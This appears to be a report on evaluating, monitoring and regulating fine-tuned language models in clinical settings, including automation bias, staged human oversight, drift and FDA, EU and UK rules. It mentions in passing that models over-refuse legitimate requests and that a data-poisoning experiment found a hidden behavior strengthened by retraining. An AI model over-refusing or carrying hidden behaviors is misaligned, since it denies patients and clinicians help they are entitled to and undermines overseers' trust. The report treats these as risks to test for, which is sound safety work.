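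Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but they warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) makes the more general point that the outcomes that matter most, such as death, have many causes besides the model. A hospital running a smaller study may have to measure something the model affects more directly instead, such as the time until a clinician answers an urgent message.

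Many studies of systems in live use measure only users' opinions. *The Daily Dose* (2026) surveyed radiation oncology clinicians one month after they began receiving automatic patient summaries by email. They rated the summaries' usefulness at 3.43 out of 5 on average, but individual ratings varied widely. Such a survey can show that staff dislike a tool, but it provides little information about errors they did not notice.

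### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Hospitals often rely on a doctor to check a model's output, but experiments on automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion) suggest that many doctors don't notice the errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

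| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If reviewers in a clinic did as well as this group, 100 wrong outputs would still lead to about 55 wrong decisions. The real number could be higher or lower, because the study used a simulated product with an unusually high error rate. Reviewers of a model that is wrong once in 200 cases have less practice at catching mistakes and more reason to trust it.

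The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drug treatment. Language models appear to have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized study in which physicians deferred to a language model even when it was wrong.

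According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a model's explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer more when an output is hard to verify. This is a particular concern with tuned models, since SFT can teach a model to write like a doctor without giving it a doctor's knowledge.

The Kenyan trial shows the opposite problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised its most serious alert, and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed it fully in only 195 cases. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases, and at least 439 of these must have involved advice they had rated safe but the clinician had ignored or only partly followed. Human review can let a model's errors through and can also discard much of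 its useful advice.

Carefully checking a model's output takes time, which may cancel the benefit of using it. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), 22 radiologists tried a locally run model. They rated its potential for assigning diagnosis codes at 9 out of 10 but the time it saved at only 3.5, because verifying a code took almost as long as looking it up.

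A clinic should measure how well the model and the reviewer perform together. During supervised use, some staff can label a sample of messages before they see the model's label. If staff catch emergencies on their own that they miss when they can see the model's label, the model is making their reviews worse. The clinic can also put invented messages with wrong labels into a training copy of the inbox and count how many of those labels staff correct. Linking each statement in a summary to the passage that supports it would make checking faster, but it would not help staff find omissions.

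### Staged oversight in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows how a clinic might gradually reduce human review. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began using an AI system to prescribe topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For roughly the next 500, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, doctors review prescriptions after the system issues them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The system's model may not be fine-tuned, but the same stages would suit one that is.

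The published accounts differ on the details, and the state's own description is stricter in some respects.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One physician approves each prescription | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
| 2 | A physician reviews decisions daily, after the fact | Physicians review decisions weekly, after the fact |
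| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | Physicians review at least 10 percent every month, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

According to the state, a company can apply to leave the first stage only after physicians have agreed with the system at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases. The system must also never have missed a hard stop, a rule that blocks it from treating certain patients, such as anyone who is pregnant. Any data breach, critical failure or severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and returns the system to full physician review. A clinic could copy this last rule so that it has decided in advance what to do when something goes wrong.

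The agreement threshold is a weak test. A physician who sees the recommendation before deciding may agree out of deference, and agreement does not show that the patient's skin improved. The threshold also counts a trivial disagreement the same as a dangerous one. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations, so the threshold may not be hard to meet. Another company in the state's program, Legion, must reach more than 98 percent agreement over 250 psychiatric drug renewals and then more than 99 percent over the next 1,000.

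Utah changed the rules for a third company, Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for many drugs. The system could originally advance to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 in each group of medications, so renewals of common drugs no longer count toward rarer ones. A hospital introducing a model in stages should likewise count cases separately for each task and language before it reduces review.

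About three months after Doctronic's launch, physicians were still approving every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents by then, but also no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. A clinic that also checks safety first should set a date for measuring benefit, or it may keep paying for a tool that is safe but doesn't help.

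### What changes after launch

A tuned model's weights stay fixed while the clinic changes, so its accuracy can decline, which is called drift. The mix of patients may change when the clinic opens a new site or a flu season begins. If more people start writing in a language that was rare in the training data, the model could miss a larger share of urgent messages even though the software has no fault.

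Documentation habits can change after deployment, for example when a hospital introduces a template or staff adopt new abbreviations. The model can also alter its own future input. When clinicians accept a draft that contains an error, the error enters the record, and the model may repeat it in the next summary. If the hospital later retrains the model on those notes, it trains the model on its own mistakes. Marking the text a model drafted allows the hospital to exclude it from retraining.

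New guidelines make the test outdated as well as the model. A model that recommends last year's dose will keep scoring well if the reference answers also date from last year. Someone has to update those answers whenever the relevant guidance changes, and then run the test again.

### Replacing the underlying model

The underlying model can change when a supplier updates it or a hospital chooses a newer one. Suppliers also retire models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 nano and all its tuned versions. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* notes that updates can change a language model's output and recommends version control. A clinic should insist on a fixed, named version and ask how much notice the supplier will give before withdrawing it.

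A hospital can't move its tuning to a new model, because tuning produces corrections to one particular set of weights. LoRA, for example, adds an adapter *BA* to the original weights *W*. Suppose the adapter raises one weight in the old model from 0.30 to 0.35. If the weight in the same position in the new model is −0.10, the adapter would change it to −0.05, and there is no reason to expect that to help. If the new model's matrices have a different size, the adapter doesn't fit at all.

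The training examples can be reused with a new model, but the team has to tune again and may need different settings. In the dental study, the DPO settings that improved four models left Gemma extracting almost nothing. Preference pairs built from the old model's mistakes may also not cover the mistakes the new one makes.

The old test results do not apply to a new model either. It may have different weak areas, refuse different requests and respond differently to the same prompt. Agweyu and colleagues describe their trial's results as a benchmark for one version at one time. The team therefore has to repeat the accuracy, refusal and privacy tests, then the silent running and the period of supervised use. It should also test the new model without tuning, because the untuned model may now be good enough.

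This makes replacement a recurring cost, which a hospital should budget for before it tunes its first model. Keeping an old open-weight model postpones the cost but does not prevent drift.

### A monitoring plan

Hospitals have little evidence on how to monitor. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers that call for clear ownership, reporting channels and rules for retiring models, but few that show how organizations put these into practice. The plan below, for a clinic that receives 200 messages per weekday, is therefore a reasoned starting point. The next section covers legal duties to monitor.

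| What to check | How often | Who reads it | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input, delays and the share of messages labeled urgent | Daily, automatically | Technical staff | Unlabeled messages, or a share outside its usual range |
| 100 random messages labeled "not urgent", mixed with some labeled urgent | Weekly | A clinician who cannot see the labels | Any missed emergency |
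| "Not urgent" messages from patients who went to an emergency department or hospital within three days | Weekly | The clinician responsible for the model | Any message that should have prompted a call |
| Labels that staff changed, and complaints | Weekly | The same clinician | A repeated type of error, or a sudden fall in corrections |
| Invented messages with wrong labels, in a training copy of the inbox | Every three months | The staff who normally check the model | Staff correct fewer than the clinic's agreed minimum |
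| A fixed set of 300 past messages | Monthly, and after any change to the model, prompt or software | Technical staff, then a clinician if labels differ | Unexplained changes, or lower recall for urgent messages |
| Recall and precision by language, age group and site | Every three months | A safety committee that includes clinicians | A group below the agreed limit |

The weekly random sample is not enough by itself. If 5 percent of messages are urgent and the model misses 2 percent of those, about one urgent message a week will be among the roughly 950 labeled "not urgent". A sample of 100 has only about a one in ten chance of including it. Reviewing the earlier messages of patients who had emergency visits finds such cases more efficiently, though it overlooks patients who went to another hospital or recovered without care. A fall in corrections may mean that the model has improved or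 that staff have stopped checking.

One named clinician should have the authority to switch the model off without waiting for a meeting. If the model misses an emergency and someone is harmed, or easily could have been, the clinic should stop automatic routing the same day and have staff read every message until the team has found the cause. The same applies if the model's version changes without warning. If performance declines more slowly, such as when recall falls in one language, the clinic can return the affected messages to full human review and keep routing the rest automatically. Staff need to keep sorting some messages by hand, or they may be out of practice when the model is off.

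After a repair, the model should go back to silent running. The clinic should withdraw it for good if the same failure returns after a repair, if a simpler system does as well, or if nobody has time to read the samples.

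## Rules and guidance for clinical use, and what they leave open

A model that a hospital tunes on its own records may need no regulator's approval, or it may count as a medical device, depending mostly on what it is for and who acts on its output. The rules differ between countries. They cover testing and documentation in much more detail than tuning.

### When US law treats software as a medical device

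In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. According to Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), AI is legally a device if it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The FDA does not usually regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling or billing. The definition depends on intended use, so whether a team used SFT, DPO or only a prompt does not affect whether its AI is a device.

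Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians, known as clinical decision support. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's notes or a guideline.
3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

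The FDA updated its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it.

The fourth condition is difficult for a language model to meet, because nobody can trace an answer back to particular weights or training examples. A model can write an explanation, but it may not reflect how the model reached the answer. Linking each recommendation to a passage in the record or a guideline gives the clinician something to check. In the 2022 version of the guidance, the FDA reasoned that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

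The table applies these rules to some common uses. The answers are a reading of the law, not FDA decisions.

| Use of the model | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Assigning billing codes | Not usually regulated |
| Extracting tumor sites for a research database | Probably not a device, if nobody uses the output to treat a patient |
| Suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor from written notes, with supporting passages | May qualify for the exclusion |
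| Writing a report from a chest X-ray | Probably a device, because the model analyzes an image |
| Telling a patient whether to go to an emergency department | Probably a device, because the advice goes to a patient |
| Labeling patient messages as urgent | Unclear, especially if staff read "not urgent" messages much later |

### Retraining within agreed limits

After the FDA authorizes a device, the maker generally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining can be such a change. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker agree on certain changes with the FDA in advance, then make them without another application.

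According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a plan lists specific changes that the maker can verify, how often they will happen, and whether they will apply everywhere or only at certain sites. For each change, the plan sets out the data, which parts of the model may change, what triggers retraining, and what results the new version must achieve. The FDA also expects an assessment of the benefits and risks. Every change must stay within the device's intended use.

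For example, a company might sell a model that reads radiology reports and flags patients who need a follow-up scan. Its plan might allow retraining four times a year on reports from at least five hospitals. The new version must find 95 percent of the patients who need a scan in a test set the training team has never seen, and recall must not fall by more than one percentage point in any age group. The company can release the new version if it passes; otherwise the old version stays in use. The company could not use this plan to add treatment advice, because that would change the model's intended use.

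These plans suit occasional retraining, with the weights fixed in between. The FDA had not approved any device that learns continuously as of November 2024, according to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate. Replacing the underlying model is hard to plan for, because the maker would have to describe and limit the effects of a model that may not exist yet.

Because a plan can allow changes at individual sites, a maker could in principle get approval to tune its model at each hospital. The approval would presumably cover only tuning that follows the maker's protocol, so a hospital that tuned the model in its own way could not rely on the plan.

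### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA wrote most of its AI policy with models that predict or classify in mind. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI, which includes large language models. The agency's announcement, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas.

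Regulators have little experience with such devices. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI and none with generative AI. But the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product with a language model, in December 2025. UpDoc converses with the patient, but a fixed protocol makes the medical decisions. The FDA may not count it as generative AI for that reason, though neither account explains the difference.

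**Risk.** The FDA suggests judging each function by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent functions give information, such as a heart disease risk score. Functions at the next level direct someone to act, those above them act under supervision, and the most independent act alone.

| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
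|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. The FDA also counts too much caution as an error, as well as too little, so a triage model that sends everyone to the emergency department would do badly.

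Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper does not explain which functions are devices, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the levels correspond to the three existing classes of medical device.

**Competency.** Because nobody can test every possible conversation with a language model, the FDA looks to how doctors qualify, through exams followed by supervised practice. A maker would first run benchmarks on the finished product, including its prompts and safeguards. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended task, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well for different patient groups. Refusing requests that the product should answer also counts as a failure.

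The maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. The FDA describes five ways to do this: testing on past patient records, silent running, conversations with trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study, which not every device would need. A model could grade the results if it was independent of both the device maker and the developer of the device's underlying model. By that standard, GPT-4 would be a poor choice to grade a model tuned on GPT-4's answers.

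Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation expert, points out a more basic gap in the paper. A maker normally derives its pass mark from the device's design requirements, but the paper does not explain how to write them for a product whose output varies (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The FDA also asks the public how large the clinical tests should be.

After release, the maker could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether stronger monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before release. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release tests only one version on one group of patients. The firm helps companies get devices authorized, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Lenz writes that the FDA has allowed similar trade-offs in earlier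 guidance but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

Monitoring is better at finding common problems than rare ones. For example, the weekly sample in the previous section's monitoring plan would usually not include a missed emergency. If the FDA accepts weaker evidence before release, patients bear more of the risk while the monitoring data accumulates. That may be reasonable for a tool that drafts acne advice, but it is much harder to justify for one that sorts reports of chest pain.

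**Master files.** A company that builds a device on someone else's model may know little about how the developer trained it. The FDA suggests that developers could voluntarily give the agency this information in a confidential master file, which device makers could cite in their applications. According to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file could cover the sources of the training data, known failures, safeguards and plans for updates. Submitting a file would not mean that the model was approved for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product was safe.

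Such a file could include some details that the model's users cannot determine themselves, such as whether a medical model started from a base or an instruct checkpoint. The FDA would see these details, but a hospital tuning the model might not. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

### Who should answer for errors

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Much of the disagreement is about who should find and pay for a model's mistakes.

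Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to take responsibility for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that developers are best placed to evaluate the devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Hospitals also say they cannot easily find faults in a system whose workings they cannot see.

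The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a liability framework in October 2026 that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA also opposes some vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover a vendor's losses. In November the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. If a hospital requires doctors to use a product, the AMA wants the hospital to share responsibility for harmful errors.

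Device makers generally want the FDA to keep its current approach. AdvaMed, their trade group, opposes monitoring requirements that add work regardless of a product's risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) accepts the two measures of risk but wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that two companies with similar products get the same answer. It also objects to treating a product as riskier only because patients use it.

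Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that companion apps and general chatbots need more oversight even if nobody markets them for health. The FDA's proposals would apply only to medical devices, so they would not cover most of these products.

All these groups would benefit from the rules they propose, so it is more useful to ask who can prevent an error. A developer can test a model before release, but only the hospital can see that a new note template has caused it to make errors. The doctor sees each case, but the mammogram experiment described earlier suggests that even experienced doctors often accept wrong suggestions.

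Contracts can leave the doctor responsible. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. But other courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do, according to Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies the role of algorithms in society. A hospital can't predict from this how a court would treat a model it had tuned itself.

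The FDA had not turned the comments into guidance by mid-November 2026, when Bettelheim reported that the agency was still considering whether it needed a new framework. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan two years later, and the main guidance came years after that.

### The European Union

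The European Union (EU) regulates a clinical model under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Software that informs such decisions normally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and record-keeping. A medical device counts as high-risk if its AI needs an independent assessment under device law. The Act also lists some uses as high-risk, including triage of emergency patients. A model that sorts a clinic's ordinary messages might or might not count as emergency triage.

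The timetable has been unstable. The European Commission proposed later dates in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Date in the original Act | Latest date in the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's own list | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

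In December 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to device law that would stop most of the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. A team planning a European release should check the current text of both laws before relying on any of these dates.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models such as Llama. Someone who tunes such a model could become its provider, and would then have to document it and publish a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens only if the tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

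No ordinary hospital project comes close to the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. For a given model, the computing power used in training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a hospital would have to fine-tune the model on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Three epochs on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each amount to 30 million tokens, about 170,000 times fewer.

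The rules for high-risk systems can still apply to the hospital if it stays below this threshold. Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives a general model a new high-risk purpose, can become the provider of that system. A hospital that tunes Llama to triage emergency patients could therefore have all of a provider's duties for the triage system without having any for Llama.

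Device law lets a hospital make a device for its own patients without the full approval process if no equivalent product on the market meets their needs. The hospital must still meet the basic safety requirements, work under a quality management system and document the device, and it can't pass the device to another organization. This exemption may suit a model tuned to one hospital's notes, but the hospital would have to explain why a commercial product would not meet its patients' needs.

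EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, into national law. Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, can be liable as its manufacturer. Changing a model's weights could well count as a substantial modification.

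### Britain and the World Health Organization

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a medical device under 2002 regulations, which put much of it in the lowest risk class, where makers assess their own products. The MHRA plans to move many products into higher classes. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents.

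The MHRA is still working out how to regulate AI. Its AI Airlock program lets companies test products with regulators and learn what evidence they need. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care, with recommendations due in 2026. The MHRA, the FDA and Canada's regulator have also jointly published principles for change control plans, but these do not specify which retraining runs a maker can do without review.

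The National Health Service (NHS) in England has rules for hospitals that use health software as well as for the companies that make it. A safety standard called DCB0160 requires an organization that introduces health software to identify hazards, keep a record of them and have a qualified clinician oversee the process. It also covers changes to existing systems, so a hospital that retrains a model should review the hazards again. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on software that drafts notes from conversations, products that use generative AI to summarize are likely to count as medical devices.

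In 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models, a category that includes current language models, with more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and health care providers. The WHO recommends that developers design models for well-defined tasks and involve patients and clinicians from the start. It wants governments to require independent audits after large-scale release, and to consider compensating injured patients without making them prove who was at fault. The recommendations are not binding and do not set test sizes or error limits.

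### Five decisions that tuning requires

The table sets these texts against five decisions that a team has to make when it tunes a model.

| Decision | FDA rules in force | FDA discussion paper | EU law | UK rules | WHO guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT or DPO | Left to the maker | Left to the maker | Left to the maker, who must document the method | Left to the maker | Not covered |
| Amount of clinician-labeled data | Representative data, no number | Asks how large clinical tests should be | Representative data with as few errors as possible, no number | No number | No number |
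| Safety tests after tuning | Those in the change control plan, if there is one | Suggests repeating the original benchmarks | Accuracy, robustness and security, with no list for tuned models | A new review of hazards | Independent audits after large-scale release |
| When retraining needs fresh review | After a significant change outside an agreed plan | Asks which changes should need it | After a substantial modification that the provider did not plan in advance | After a significant change | Not specified |
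| Responsibility when a hospital tunes a supplier's model | Unclear | Asks who should monitor | Often the hospital, if the change is substantial | The hospital for safe use, the maker for the device | Shared duties, with no fixed division |

**Choosing SFT or DPO.** None of the texts recommends a method, and there is little reason for them to. A rule that favored either method would be wrong for some tasks. After DPO, the infertility model lost more than half its correct diagnoses, while four of the five dental models improved. Regulators can detect such damage by testing the finished model, if the tests cover the skills DPO might have harmed.

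**How much labeled data is enough?** The requirement for representative data is sensible but vague. The pathology project needed between 43 and 100 training reports, while eviction histories took thousands, so a single minimum for all projects would make no sense. The number of test cases, however, can be calculated from the error rate a clinic will accept, as in the triage test plan described earlier. Regulators could require makers to state that error rate and calculate the test size from it. At present, a team can call a test on 200 messages a validation study without saying what such a small test could have missed.

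**Which safety tests to repeat.** The FDA's ten test areas are the most useful list here. Testing them would reveal whether a model had stopped recognizing emergencies or begun to over-refuse, but they include no specific test for memorized patient records or emergent misalignment. The European Data Protection Board partly addresses memorized records. It said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, and a hospital would need something like the leak test described earlier to show this. Refusals can change even between two training runs on the same data, so the safest policy is to repeat every safety test after every run.

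The rules give the most help in deciding when retraining needs a new review. In both the United States and the EU, a maker can avoid one by planning changes in advance and keeping to the plan. Unplanned changes are more difficult. Retraining on 500 more messages from the same clinic may look minor, but in the poisoning experiments, clean data sometimes strengthened a hidden behavior, so the size of a change to the data is a poor guide to its effect. The FDA is considering options that range from a note in the maker's own files to authorization before release. If a hospital's model is not a device, no regulator reviews retraining, so the hospital has to set its own rule.

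**Who is responsible for a tuned model.** Suppose a supplier sells a triage model, a hospital tunes it on 2,000 of its own messages, and the tuned model labels a heart attack "not urgent". The supplier can blame the tuning, and the hospital can blame the original model. EU law comes closest to an answer, because a substantial change can make the hospital the provider, but lawyers can argue about what is substantial. The FDA's discussion paper covers changes by the device maker and by the developer of the underlying model, which are different from a customer changing the weights. The AMA's proposal protects doctors who use a product "as intended", but it is unclear whose intention counts after tuning.

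The hospital can make such a dispute easier to settle by keeping the original model, every tuned version and a log of each request. It can then run the same message several times through both the original and the tuned model. If the original reliably labels the message urgent and the tuned model does not, the tuning probably caused the error. If neither labels it urgent, the original model already had the fault, though the hospital's tests should perhaps have found it.

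The contract should also state whether the hospital may change the weights, who tests the result, how much notice the supplier gives before an update, and who pays if a patient is harmed. A supplier may refuse responsibility for a model that someone else has changed. In that case, the hospital should include the cost of insurance and possible claims when it compares tuning with buying a finished product.

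### Detailed rules or flexible ones

Detailed rules would help hospitals compare products and make weak testing harder to hide. Small hospitals may need this detail most, since few have a statistician who can design a test. Detailed rules could also bring more products under review. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that many companies stick to administrative tools until the FDA explains what it will require, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". In early 2025, the American College of Radiology argued that the FDA needed to update its approval process for generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

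The argument for flexible rules is that the technology changes faster than the rules. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, advised the FDA in a letter to find out where existing rules fail before writing new ones for generative AI. A rule based on the models of 2024 might have required exam scores that nearly every strong model now achieves. The Chamber of Commerce gives another reason for flexibility, warning that sharp boundaries between risk levels would lead companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the actual risk.

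According to RAPS, Peter Elkin, a member of the FDA's advisory panel on generative AI, argued that local governance may matter more than national governance because values are often local. A rural clinic with one doctor on duty may reasonably accept a different number of false alarms than a large hospital would.

The evidence on tuning methods is too thin and too dependent on the task to support a rule about SFT, DPO or the number of training examples. But the calculation of how large a safety test must be stays the same for each new model, as does the need to know which version handled a patient's message. Regulators could therefore require a stated error limit, a test large enough to check it, repeated safety tests after every change and a record of each version, while leaving the training method to the team. The clinical error limit would still have to vary with the task, because missing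 a stroke is far more serious than missing a request for a vaccination record.
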